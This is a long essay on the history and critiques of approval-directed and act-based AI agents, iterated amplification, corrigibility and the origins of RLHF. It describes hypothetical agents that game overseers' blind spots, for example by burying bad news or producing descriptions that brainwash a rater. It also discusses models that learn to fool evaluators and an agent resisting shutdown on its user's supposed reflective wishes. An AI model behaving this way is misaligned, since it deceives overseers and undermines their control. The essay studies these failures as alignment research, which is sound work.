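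The apathetic Hugh is less reassuring than Christiano made him sound. Inattention makes Arthur lackadaisical only if it lowers Hugh's standards evenly. Real inattention is patchy. If Hugh never reads past the first page of a report, and bad news on page one costs a report some of its rating, then an agent that maximizes his ratings will put the bad news on page two. It need not intend to hide anything, and it won't fight Hugh if he asks for a different layout. But this agent isn't slack either. It has found the blind spot as reliably as an agent that was looking for one. (Later experiments on misled raters, which have a section of their own below, look for this pattern in trained models.)

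The part of the claim about motives holds up. An agent that wants only to take actions its overseer, Hugh, approves of has no reason to keep a mistaken specification in place. Whether the mistake is noticed depends on whether Hugh can see it.

### The crater of good-enough behaviours

In *Act based agents*, Christiano imagined a landscape of possible interpretations of what people want. One point in it is exactly right, and around that point lies a "massive crater" of interpretations that are wrong but good enough. An agent anywhere in the crater knows, for example, that it should ask the user what to do and shouldn't manipulate her. If it does these things, it will keep learning and eventually reach the right point.

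He argued that landing in the crater should be easy, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that a user doesn't want her agent to kill her. She wouldn't approve of it, she wouldn't do it herself, and it doesn't serve anything she is trying to do. Even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

Yudkowsky disagreed, and Christiano reported his objection in a comment under the essay on Arbital. A system that learns to predict people will learn general rules about their behaviour, and one such rule might be that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility. The system would have to fill in what counts as utility, how likely strange possibilities are, and how to reason about choices. Its version of these might fit everything people had done so far and still differ from theirs. If a situation came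 up in which the differences mattered, the system could predict approval for killing its users because that would maximize expected utility as it had learned to calculate it.

Christiano was "not impressed". This prediction about people looks comically bad to other people, so the only question is how hard it would be for a machine to see that. He thought it would be easy. People talk about their decisions and have discussed this very kind of error in advance, so a machine only has to infer that someone who calls an action a catastrophic mistake won't take it. Maximizing expected utility is also a poor description of what people do, even in ordinary cases, so a good predictor wouldn't settle on it. In a strange new case, the machine only has to detect that the rules it has learned conflict, and that it is therefore uncertain, rather than predict correctly.

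The two men went over the same ground in more detail in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page about AI systems that carry out limited orders. Such a system is known as a genie, after Bostrom. Yudkowsky preferred a genie that gets each of its short-term objectives from people, tries not to affect anything needlessly, and reports the large effects it expects so that people can check them. Christiano proposed a modification:

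1. Take any genie that is safe as long as people supervise it.
2. Whenever it would have consulted a person, let it do so only with some small probability.
3. The rest of the time, let it predict what the person would have said and act on the prediction.

He wanted the modification because a genie that always asks becomes impractical. People may need advice from AI systems to answer its questions, and those systems will have questions of their own, so the demand for human effort can grow exponentially. And he claimed that the modification adds little risk. If the person behaves sensibly, the new system can fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have, or if it makes a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong. (He set aside one case, in which the system comes to believe that it is inside a simulation whose human is about to be replaced by a hostile superintelligence.)

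In *My weak claim is that the*, a comment on that thread, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted a weaker version of this but asked to whom the error would be obvious. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, which is reasonable given its evidence but absurd to anyone who can see the balls. The hidden balls stand for the parts of a person's values and reasoning that past behaviour doesn't reveal.

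He was more worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of saying something important in each round of commands. A system that always predicts the most likely response will predict that she says nothing, and it will be right 99% of the time. But if the rounds are independent, the chance that she would stay silent for a hundred of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the system has left out something she would have said, even though no single prediction looks unreasonable. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that her silence becomes less plausible with each round, so that by the hundredth it is a large error, but doubted that a system with patchy knowledge of people would notice, especially if there was no final round and things got gradually worse.

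Part of this trouble depends on how the system uses its predictions. If it drew each response at random, in proportion to its probability, it would include the missing remark about as often as the real person would. The barrel example is harder to answer. Christiano reasonably requires that the machine detect when it is uncertain, but the AI in Yudkowsky's example has no sign that the tenth barrel is different. The remaining disagreement is about how often real situations resemble that barrel. Christiano has the stronger case on the extreme example, because anybody who has used a recent language model can confirm that it predicts people will object to being killed. That doesn't settle what such a system would predict about a proposal nobody has discussed.

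### Approval as one more thing to maximize

Christiano's essay proposed programming the agent, Arthur, to loop over every action and take the one with the highest expected rating from its overseer, Hugh. A commenter asked whether the point hadn't been to avoid this kind of maximization. Arthur still maximizes a number, even though the number doesn't measure money or paperclips. If reward hacking comes from maximizing a flawed number, it matters little that this one is a prediction of what Hugh would say.

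Ryan Carey made a precise version of this point under *Act based agents* on Arbital. He accepted that an action close to a good one will probably be good too if the agent draws its actions from roughly the range of things people do. But an agent that optimizes searches beyond that range for the highest-scoring action, which may be extreme or one that nobody foresaw.

Suppose, for example, that Arthur can choose among a million actions. The best ordinary action has a predicted rating of 0.95, but the predictor mistakenly gives one catastrophic action a rating of 0.99. An agent that picks at random chooses the catastrophic action one time in a million. An agent that picks at random from the top-rated 1% chooses it one time in ten thousand. (This is a simple form of *quantilizing*, the alternative Carey mentioned.) An agent that picks the highest-rated action chooses it every time, though the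 predictor is equally accurate in all three cases.

Another commenter argued that the approval-directed rule would fail even if the agent, Arthur, could perfectly predict the approval of his overseer, Hugh. The commenter imagined a computer with unlimited power and a scan of Hugh accurate to the atom. For each action Arthur could take, the computer shows a simulated copy of Hugh a detailed description of the action and has him register his approval on a dial. Arthur then takes the action that got the highest setting. The commenter concluded that this search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes the simulated Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

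Christiano gave three answers. First, the computer will find such a sequence only if it searches over whole sequences, and Arthur is supposed to search over single actions. Second, the harm would come from Hugh reading the description, and carrying out the actions need not do any harm. Third, Hugh should be smarter than whatever process generates the proposals, which was the idea behind iterated amplification. But Christiano conceded that even a stupid process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches for long enough.

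The first answer is stronger when actions are small. If Arthur writes with an alphabet of 30 characters and Hugh approves each keystroke, Arthur has only 30 options, and none of them is likely to hypnotize anyone. If an action is a whole message of 100 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ options. Christiano never fixed the size, and one reason to make actions large is that a keystroke is hard to judge without knowing what the message will say. The second answer helps less than it seems to. If Arthur picks an action because its description overwhelmed Hugh, nobody has judged what the action will do, so it could be harmless gibberish or anything else.

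Yudkowsky put the same concern to Christiano on Arbital in terms of prediction. Suppose Arthur correctly predicts that Christiano would approve a proposal, and the proposal kills Christiano. Arthur came to consider it because the search selects for extreme proposals that people approve of by mistake. Arthur has made no error about people, so it doesn't help that such errors are mostly harmless. Yudkowsky said that if someone could write down a useful AI that never killed anyone except through a factual mistake, the central problem of the field would be solved, and that Christiano had not yet done this. He expected Christiano to answer each such case with a further refinement, and neither to convince the other.

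Christiano's replies in that thread were mainly about mispredictions, and on that subject they are persuasive. The field worried about failures in which an AI intelligently pursues an alien goal, and a wrong guess about a person's instructions doesn't usually lead to one. He wrote that failures from wrong guesses "don't look malignant". He also thought a program could learn to flag most instructions to which a person might object vigorously, though it might fail if something were optimizing plans to get past it, which he thought should never happen. He added that approval-direction could introduce problems that imitation does not, depending on how people set it up.

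Those qualifications are a large concession. An agent that imitates its user never searches for the option she is worst at judging, but an agent that maximizes predicted approval does exactly that, and this is the search Christiano wanted to rule out. Carey's objection therefore counts mainly against approval-directed agents, and much less against the imitators that Christiano had put in the same class.

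Christiano's remedy was internal approval-direction, since Hugh would disapprove of searching for arguments that fool him. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, he claimed that such an agent would not exploit errors in Hugh's ratings. One early reader replied that this only moves the problem down a level, since Hugh can be fooled about a step of reasoning as well as about an action. Christiano answered that the problem arises only if something goal-directed lies beneath the lowest level that Hugh approves, and that simple rules and algorithms could be used there instead. But by the time of the hypercomputer exchange, he described internal approval as "not really relevant" to advanced AI built with methods like today's, in which training shapes the reasoning and no one approves its steps. His answer might still work for a system designed part by part.

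A defender of the idea argued in 2019 that Arthur takes whatever action a predictor outputs at each moment, so its policy isn't the product of a search for the most reward. In his view, an agent needs a very specific kind of policy to seek power or resist correction, and such a policy is extremely unlikely to arise unless the agent is maximizing a reward, which reliably produces one. Errors in the predictor would then make Arthur worse at its job without turning it against anyone. This is a fair point about long-term schemes, but it doesn't apply to the misleading report that earns 0.9, which requires no scheme. Another participant in the discussion doubted that approval was much more robust than the alternatives, since a system still has to learn what it means for a person to consider something at length.

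### Goals inside the predictor

Everything so far assumes that Arthur contains a predictor that only predicts. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that such a predictor could exist at the level of ability Christiano needed. Christiano set out their argument in a long comment, and it goes roughly as follows.

People choose their actions, and even what to think about next, partly for the results they expect. To predict what a skilled person will do in a new situation, a machine must often work out what would succeed there. A good predictor of people therefore needs some machinery for choosing means to ends. Designers who build this machinery on purpose face all the dangers of building a goal-directed agent. If they instead train a network until it predicts well, the machinery will probably appear anyway, in a form that nobody understands. So a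 design that assumes a good predictor of people may leave out the hard part, which is building that predictor safely.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly right about this, and he believed that many machine learning researchers would agree with the substance, but he disagreed about what to do. Yudkowsky concluded that the field needed a better theory of goal-directed reasoning, and probably new kinds of AI, before anyone could build a safe system. Christiano wanted to start with existing training methods because nobody knew how to make even the resulting systems safe, they gave researchers something concrete to work on, and the work would matter most if powerful AI arrived soon.

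Christiano had also raised a similar objection himself. His 2014 essay on Arbital considers building AI by blind search, in which a program tries many possible agents and keeps those whose behaviour scores well. The designers could select for high approval in tests, but that would not make the selected agents care about approval elsewhere. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people don't reliably try to have as many as they can. Christiano at first concluded that such a search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents, and he hoped that AI would be developed another way. He later added a note withdrawing that conclusion. He now thought that powerful blind search, or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks), could probably produce these agents, and he made it his priority to show how or to find out exactly what stood in the way.

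Christiano's replies weakened this objection the least. Rating each action separately, like any myopic training, removes one reason for long-term scheming but can't rule out others. Christiano was right that anyone training an agent towards a chosen goal faces the same difficulty, so it is no reason to prefer goals to approval. But it does mean that the claims about Arthur's motives describe a rule for choosing actions, and that a system trained to follow the rule might not follow it.

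### Whether anyone would notice in time

Christiano's remaining defence was that people could correct whatever went wrong. Designers can lock a goal-directed agent into subtler mistakes than a wrong goal, such as giving too much weight to wildly improbable events or handling infinite quantities badly. Arthur's designers have to settle very little in advance. When something unforeseen comes up, Arthur does what they approve of at that point, including looking for flaws in its own design if they want that. It can also change its overseer, so bootstrapping to better overseers requires only that each one can recognise an improvement and approves of the change.

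Christiano regarded this as a central advantage over Yudkowsky's approach and thought no one had answered it well. The best answer he could think of was that an agent with a faulty way of reasoning might do serious damage before anyone corrected it. For instance, someone might persuade it to give up everything it had for a tiny chance of an astronomical reward. He thought this was a real but separate problem, since people could make the same mistake without any AI.

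A commenter on the essay found a weaker spot, the choice of overseer. If Hugh can appoint a new one, a manipulator has to persuade him only once, which is far easier than influencing each of Arthur's later decisions. After that, Hugh's disapproval no longer counts. Approval protects least against a single act that looks good to Hugh when he approves it. The handover is such an act, so the design's most valuable feature, its openness to change, is exposed to this kind of error.

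Overseers also need to understand an agent's actions to correct it. In *Act based agents* Christiano wrote that the whole process must stay comprehensible to people, and that the agent doesn't take an action if they can't see how it helps them. That holds only if overseers reject what they don't understand, but people often approve of things because an expert seems confident. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier welcome for decisions too subtle for Hugh to follow. Much of Arthur's promised usefulness lay in plans beyond Hugh's understanding, and the requirement would rule those out.

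In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano gave the example of a user who tells an agent to paint all the cars pink. He expected the agent to treat this as evidence about which steps she would approve of. She would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the agent would learn to avoid them without anyone having to define a side effect. Yudkowsky wanted people to solve such problems themselves, so that they could be certain the problems had been solved. Christiano preferred to turn as many as possible into learning problems and then see which were hard. He pointed out that hand-written solutions had a poor record against learned ones, and suggested that they could at least agree that the difficulty was an empirical question.

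Yudkowsky replied that the evidence might come too late. If simple systems failed, Christiano could say that more capable ones would predict better, and the world might end before they did. Even if the simple systems worked, Yudkowsky could say that the tests had been too similar to the training and that nobody had checked the part everything depended on. In the earlier thread he had compared the task to building a space shuttle, where one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy the craft, and he suspected that Christiano didn't share his sense of how quickly small structural faults become fatal. He didn't object to people trying both approaches in parallel.

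## Why the proposals stopped being discussed as designs of their own

Researchers gradually stopped discussing the approval-directed agent as a design of its own, and nobody announced the change. In posts from 2014 to 2016, Christiano described approval-directed agents, and act-based agents generally, as systems that somebody might build and use. In June 2017 he used them as examples in an argument about corrigibility. In November 2018 the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, republished the 2014 essay as background to iterated amplification. A 2020 survey of eleven proposals for safe AI treated approval mainly as one way to train a model within that scheme. In March 2026 a researcher who distrusted the scheme tried to extract the idea from it.

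Several explanations fit these dates, and more than one may be true. Claims about causes are mostly inference, because it is much harder to find out why people stopped writing about the proposals than to find what Christiano and his readers wrote.

### Approval as a step in iterated amplification

Christiano's original agent could do no better than the weaker of Arthur and the overseer, Hugh, so a very capable Arthur needed a very capable Hugh. On a 2018 episode of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Christiano described what happens without such an overseer. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and see how it turns out, or he can refuse. Christiano said that refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

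Iterated amplification is a procedure for building a stronger overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it in terms of a person, H, and a model, M:

1. H answers a question with M's help, for example by splitting it into easier questions and passing those to M. Hubinger calls this combination Amp(M).
2. Training brings M closer to what Amp(M) would say, or to what it would approve of. This step is known as distillation, because it packs the work of the whole team into one model.
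3. The improved M becomes H's new helper, and the procedure starts again.

In the accelerator case, H may be unable to follow the whole argument but might still be able to ask M whether the magnets are strong enough, what harm a failure would do and which step of the argument is weakest.

Distillation comes in two main versions. If Mₙ is the model after n rounds and Q is a question, the next model learns as follows:

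$$\text{imitation:}\quad M_{n+1}(Q)\approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)(Q)$$

$$\text{approval:}\quad \max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{rating of } M_{n+1}(Q)\text{ by }\mathrm{Amp}(M_n)\right]$$

The approval version closely resembles the 2014 proposal, with M as Arthur and Amp(M) as Hugh and his AI assistants, but it uses approval at a different time. Arthur was supposed to choose each action by predicting how Hugh would rate it, whereas M receives ratings during training, and its later choices depend on what it learned from them.

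Christiano described this change of role in September 2019, in the comments on another of his posts. He wrote that imitation learning, approval-direction and narrow value learning were three candidates for the distillation step. He didn't intend any of them to exceed its overseer's abilities, because the AI that people finally used would have learned from an even smarter overseer. He added that narrow value learning was realistically something to use for that step, not "as your whole AI". A reader replied that *Act based agents* had referred to the "users" of such systems, as though the systems were complete.

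The essay had already been republished in November 2018 as the first post in "basic intuitions", the second part of a series on iterated amplification. Two short posts followed it, one about bootstrapping and one about people who answer questions by consulting one another. In a note at the top, Christiano wrote that these intuitions might be more important than the scheme itself, though they were much less formal. He was clearly still interested in approval, but anyone who first read the essay in 2018 read it as motivation for iterated amplification.

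It also became hard to tell how much of the safety argument still depended on approval. In *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these discussions, collected misunderstandings that he thought he and others had cleared up. One commenter was still unsure why anyone should expect iterated amplification to avoid catastrophe, and considered three possible reasons. Human imitation or approval might be a safe starting point that amplification keeps safe, nearly corrigible systems might tend to become more corrigible, or researchers might invent ways to improve a model's behaviour in the worst case. As the commenter understood an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky thought Christiano was relying on the safe starting point, and Christiano answered that he was relying on the worst-case techniques. If so, approval had become a way to make the model capable, and the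 safety argument depended on those techniques.

Hubinger's survey gives a good picture of what remained by 2020. Five of its eleven entries have "amplification" in their names, including approval-based amplification. Hubinger, then at MIRI, asked whether each entry's training objective is good, whether training yields a model that really pursues it, whether a leading developer could afford the training, and whether the result would be capable enough to be worth having.

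Approval looked worse than imitation on the first of these. Unlimited rounds of imitation would in theory produce the equivalent of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, while approval would produce a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win their approval. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about the second tree, because any of the models might game its ratings. The approval version also directly rewards M for fooling H, which could make M more likely to hide facts or obscure its internal workings.

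A model trained on approval might learn faster and end up more capable than one trained to imitate, because people often recognise good ideas they couldn't have come up with. But it might also learn to produce ideas that sound compelling and are worthless. Hubinger pointed out that if their worthlessness took a long time to show, the method would look better than it was.

In a footnote, Hubinger wrote that approval-based amplification could produce approval-directed agents if the overseer could verify that the trained model was myopic, meaning that it chose its outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. He was treating approval-direction, which in 2014 had been a rule that the designers wrote down, as a property that a trained model might lack and that someone would have to check for.

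Absorption into a larger scheme is the explanation with the most direct evidence, since Christiano himself described approval's new role. We can still only infer that this is why people stopped discussing approval separately. If so, approval would have lost attention whenever the scheme did. Christiano's own research moved on from the scheme, and later commenters asked him how he had got from corrigibility to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

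### Christiano's own revisions

Christiano may have decided against the proposals himself, and he certainly changed them. In one note, he withdrew his claim that blind search could not produce approval-directed agents. He must have written it before the end of 2016, because in it he looks forward to publishing his further work by then. In a second note, next to the three ways of defining approval, he says that he now thought it possible to aim for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent. That is closest to learning from examples, the version he had felt least comfortable with in 2014.

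Both notes extend the proposal to more kinds of AI, which suggests the idea had not been abandoned. They also bring it closer to ordinary machine learning, where an approval-directed agent is harder to tell apart from other systems trained on human judgements.

Christiano's changes to *Concrete approval-directed agents* are better evidence of doubt. He removed the "watchdog" filter without replacing it, since the fault-finding algorithm or another approval-directed agent could do the same job. The operator's main protection against manipulation was then advice from other AI systems, some slightly weaker than the one she was judging. He didn't know how well this would work once the systems were much cleverer than her. One remedy he suggested was to train them to mimic people instead of maximizing approval.

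In the same post, he compared a working version to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every original plank. He still expected the work to be worthwhile, because the theoretical difficulties affected most practical work on alignment and so mattered even to people with no interest in approval-direction. Approval-directed agents were a simple, concrete setting for thinking about them.

Someone who values a design partly as a setting for studying problems can move on from it without deciding that it was wrong. Christiano plausibly did this, but he doesn't say so in these posts, and in a note he added in 2018 he still recommended the intuitions.

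### Corrigibility and intent alignment

Christiano also began using another term for what he wanted. On 10 June 2017 he published *Corrigibility*, a post with the same title as the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, and used the term as broadly as he could. In this sense, a corrigible system helps its overseer find and correct her mistakes, keeps her informed, leaves her in control of her resources, and makes sure that it continues to do these things.

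Christiano made two claims about act-based agents. The first was that such an agent will be corrigible if its overseer wants it to be. It turns off when she presses the shutdown button because she prefers that it turn off. Soares and colleagues had tried to design an agent's incentives so that it would neither prevent nor cause a button press, but Christiano thought an act-based agent did not need such incentives.

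The second claim was that a corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible. Suppose an agent that is slightly wrong about its overseer's preferences is designing its successor. An ordinary goal-directed agent would pass on its own preferences, errors included. A corrigible agent knows that the overseer would prefer to have the errors corrected, even if it doesn't know what they are. Christiano called the region from which agents improve in this way a "basin of attraction". He contrasted such agents with one that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, and that would become the overseer's adversary if its values were even slightly off.

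The basin is the same idea as the crater in *Act based agents*. The earlier post gave the crater as a reason to build act-based agents, but in 2017 Christiano gave the basin as a reason to want corrigibility. Act-based agents were now one way to get corrigibility, and he was sure there were others. His "concrete case" was an approval-directed agent, with approval represented by the answer to a question about how happy the overseer would be if the agent took a certain action.

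In April 2018 he defined his subject even more generally. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, he wrote that an AI is aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". If H prefers oranges and the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes apples, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. He later called this *intent alignment*, and when Daniel Filan asked him in a 2021 podcast interview what alignment was, he gave the same definition under that name.

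This definition doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions. An approval-directed agent could meet it, and so could an agent with long-term goals if it had the right ones. Christiano didn't mention approval in the 2018 post, and he didn't set out to replace the older term. He had called his subject "the AI control problem", following Bostrom, and changed the name because some people objected to the word "control".

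The newer terms lasted much better. Among the posts that link to *Corrigibility*, at least eight published since 2023 have "corrigible" or "corrigibility" in their titles, and only the 2026 attempt at a revival has "approval-directed". The comparison isn't fair, since writers who link to a post about corrigibility are likely to be writing about corrigibility, but it does show that people kept discussing the aim after they stopped discussing the design. Some of them rejected the connection between the two. A 2024 proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal disputed Christiano's view that it would emerge from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

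Christiano's posts document the change of vocabulary, but its effect on the older proposals has to be inferred. A word for a property has an advantage over a word for a design because researchers can keep using it when they change their minds about how to build the system.

### What "short-term" was supposed to mean

In *Act based agents*, Christiano wrote that the key difference between these agents and ordinary rational agents was "not entirely clear", and readers were still trying to work it out more than three years later.

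The question came up in September 2019 because Christiano was discussing whether well-behaved AI systems could acquire money and influence for their users as effectively as badly behaved ones could for themselves. Readers had understood act-based agents to serve small wishes, such as making an appointment for Tuesday, and acquiring influence didn't sound like one of those. Christiano replied that he didn't use "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably. A reader quoted *Act based agents*, where he seemed to do so. Christiano agreed that he had and apologised for the confusion.

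Issa Rice, another participant, then listed six ways in which a preference could be "short" or "long":

- It can concern the near or the distant future.
- It can be about the next action or about a goal to pursue without limit.
- The person can hold it now or only after much thought.
- The search for a way to satisfy it can be shallow or deep.
- The AI can aim at "whatever the user wants" or at the particular thing it takes that to be.
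- The user may have to understand the AI's reasons herself, or she may only need a way to evaluate them with help.

Christiano answered that he meant "short" in the first two senses but "long" in the third, because there he was talking about what a person would prefer on reflection. He regarded the rest as separate matters.

A commenter on Wei Dai's list used AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, to explain short-term preferences on reflection. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests without any search. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after an enormous amount of search. That preference concerns only the next move, but it takes into account how the move affects the rest of the game.

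Another participant thought that an agent serving people's preferences about the near future would bring them candy, since they like the taste and refuse candy only to protect their long-term health. Christiano replied that people rank what happens in the near future partly by its later consequences. Someone who cares about her health would therefore rank eating candy this afternoon low, and the agent wouldn't bring any.

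This answer works, but its emphasis on reflection makes it harder to ensure that the agent can be turned off. Wei Dai pointed out that an agent serving its user's reflective preferences might decide, rightly or wrongly, that on reflection she would want it to keep running, and it would then resist her attempts to shut it down. Christiano replied that he had never defined corrigibility as satisfying reflective preferences. He added that it might be wise to always enforce corrigibility, even against those preferences, to protect against errors. That precaution is sensible, but it is the kind of special safeguard he had thought act-based agents could do without.

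Wei Dai noted that the meaning of "act-based" had changed. It had once meant a fairly simple AI that tries to do the kind of thing a person would do, but most people had come to use it for an AI that satisfies the short-term preferences someone would have on reflection. He thought this newer kind of AI no longer seemed particularly "act-based".

Confusion alone can't explain the decline, although it is well documented. Christiano called his definition of alignment "extremely imprecise" and gave roughly even odds that anyone would find a clean concept of corrigibility, yet both terms became widely used. A more likely reason is that the new meaning was too broad. Almost everyone would like an AI that takes the next step they would want on reflection, so a term for that no longer distinguishes one design from others.

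### Refutation, and a method that worked

Critics raised serious objections to the proposals, above all that a search for actions people approve of finds the ones they approve of by mistake. Christiano replied that searching over single actions keeps the agent from brainwashing Hugh. Issa Rice's notes, *Possibility of act-based agents*, add that Christiano sometimes wrote as though "help me stay in control" were a single action, which weakens that reply.

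There is little evidence that these objections ended the discussion. Yudkowsky made his in 2015 and 2016, but Christiano was unconvinced on the main points and kept working on the idea. Several others, including the thought experiment with unlimited computing power, appeared as comments on the republished essay, which was already part of another scheme. Most of the objections also apply to approval-based amplification and RLHF, which people kept developing or studying. The criticism may have had an indirect effect by persuading Christiano that approval needed a much stronger overseer, but that too is an inference.

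The success of assistants trained with RLHF can't have started the decline, because InstructGPT came out in 2022, four years after the republication and two years after Hubinger's survey. It may have prolonged the decline, since anyone interested in training on approval could now study working models trained on human judgements. Christiano's career suggests an earlier connection between the decline and practical work on training models. According to Filan's introduction to the 2021 interview, Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He was therefore turning to practical work in the years when he stopped presenting approval-directed agents as complete systems, though the overlap doesn't show that one caused the other.

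### The revival of 2026

On 18 March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, published *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*. He wrote that he had always doubted iterated amplification (IDA) and wanted to rescue the idea of approval-directed agents "from its IDA baggage". He thought that people who rejected IDA might also reject the intuition behind approval-directed agents. This is the clearest support for the view that absorption into IDA harmed the idea.

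Byrnes named two unsolved problems and credited both to Demski's 2018 discussion. The first is that a capable AI would consider billions or trillions of plans, too many for people to evaluate, so a learned model must stand in for the overseer, and nobody knows what happens when its judgements differ from hers. The second is the overseer's ignorance, since a faithful model of her can't evaluate a plan that uses terms she has never heard of. Christiano had faced both problems in 2014, and Byrnes didn't accept his later solutions.

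Byrnes added an example from human psychology. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines that Hugh would be appalled if he knew of it now. This gives Alex a reason to drop the plan even if he is certain it would work. Byrnes takes this to show that a generally intelligent mind can work in something like an approval-directed way.

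The example shows that present approval can restrain a capable planner, but not that it does so reliably. Byrnes granted that Alex might go ahead anyway if other motives outweighed this one. A commenter objected that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes didn't claim to have a solution, and he told readers that the post contained no plan for aligning AI.

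Other researchers studied the approval of actions without using the name "approval-directed". *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to Farquhar and colleagues' work, tested agents that got their approval from trained classifiers. It concluded that the main difficulty had moved from proving the concept to building approval models that are reliable and have enough foresight to keep the agent useful.

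## The view that RLHF is a first version of the proposal

The case for treating RLHF as an early form of approval-direction rests mainly on Christiano's account of why he helped develop it. He worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defending that work against people in AI safety who thought it had done more harm than good.

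### Why build a version that would probably fail

Christiano started from beliefs he said he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to produce actions they judged highly. He contrasted this with trying to write down the human utility function or formally define properties like corrigibility.

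He had given Hugh nearly the same advice in 2014. In both cases the judge thinks about the future, and the designers don't have to give the machine a goal about it.

Christiano expected simple versions of this strategy to run into trouble, and thought they might turn out to be unworkable. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and a treacherous turn might do its damage faster than anyone could react. It is also hard to tell during training how likely such a turn is. He thought it very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. But many of the possible remedies still train a model on expensive evaluations of its actions. In iterated amplification, for example, copies of the AI help the person, but she still evaluates what the AI does.

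Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on human judgements would cost too much, so they had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. Nobody could try the more ambitious schemes, because those also needed a practical method for learning from costly feedback. Christiano worked on RLHF to provide such a method and to get people interested in its deeper problems.

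His timetable fits this explanation. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using feedback generated by a program, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Christiano next planned to apply the method to language models by the middle of 2018 and build a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. Both plans were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. An early attempt with Alec Radford, using an older kind of language model, didn't look promising enough to scale up. Still, he had scheduled amplification to follow about six months after RLHF, which is hard to explain if he regarded RLHF as the finished product.

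Christiano recalled his plans this way after critics had attacked the results, so his earlier writing is better evidence of what he originally intended.

### The post of 2015

Christiano wrote that his first post on the topic was from 2015, but he didn't give its title. The most likely candidate, judging by its content, is the Arbital post *Efficient feedback*, which describes two ways to train a question-answering system.

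One way is to train the system to imitate answers that people write. The post gives several drawbacks. A good answer that differs from the human one counts as a failure. The system learns to answer as a person would, even when it could do better or would be clearer in plain, mechanical language. It also gets no practice with situations it will create for itself, such as a user explaining a mistake it has just made.

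The alternative is to have people score the system's own answers. This takes more work, because the scores apply to one system's answers and developers can't simply reuse them for the next system. The answers also change as the system improves, so people have to keep scoring.

The proposed remedy is to train an "evaluator" to predict people's ratings and use it to train the question-answering system, with both trained in parallel. Researchers now call such an evaluator a reward model. The post also considers whether people should score answers or compare them. One advantage of comparisons is that they still work when standards rise. A reply that earns 8 out of 10 while the system is weak might deserve only 5 once the system is strong, so the old score would be wrong, but a judgement that the reply was better than another would still hold. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons to train InstructGPT.

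*Efficient feedback* gives two motives for the research. Methods in which people interact more with the system tend to be better for keeping control of it, and more efficient feedback would make those methods more competitive. The burden of collecting feedback was also already preventing experiments on many parts of the control problem. If this is the 2015 post, Christiano had these reasons for working on RLHF well before there was a commercial product to justify.

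*Counterfactual oversight* also connects this work to approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that predicts when people would object to something if they had foreseen it. Like Arthur, it mostly predicts the judgement instead of asking for it, so the imagined judge can even be a whole democracy. *Efficient feedback* describes the cost of human judgements as an especially important obstacle to implementing counterfactual oversight. An Arbital essay on the cost of control uses approval-directed agents, based on counterfactual oversight, as its main example of an aligned system that might have only a fixed overhead compared with an unaligned one.

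Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that its analysis of counterfactual oversight applies more or less directly to supervised learning systems that people were likely to build anyway, even though the idea sounds exotic. Christiano also had funding to research the idea. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for his project "Counterfactual Human Oversight", which he proposed as a middle course between autonomous systems that might pursue the wrong goal and human control that would become more limiting and expensive as AI improved.

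Christiano's 2023 essay traces RLHF to the general strategy of evaluating actions, but it doesn't mention approval-directed agents. The link from that strategy to Arthur has to come from Christiano's earlier posts.

### What people rated, and how far ahead the agents looked

The idea of maximizing predicted human feedback predates Christiano's proposal. In 2009 Brad Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a method for training an agent with a person's praise and criticism. In one test the person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval. The program learned to predict this feedback for each place it could put a piece, and chose the place with the highest prediction. When choosing, it didn't consider the feedback that later moves might receive, because Knox and Stone assumed that someone who judges a move has already considered its consequences.

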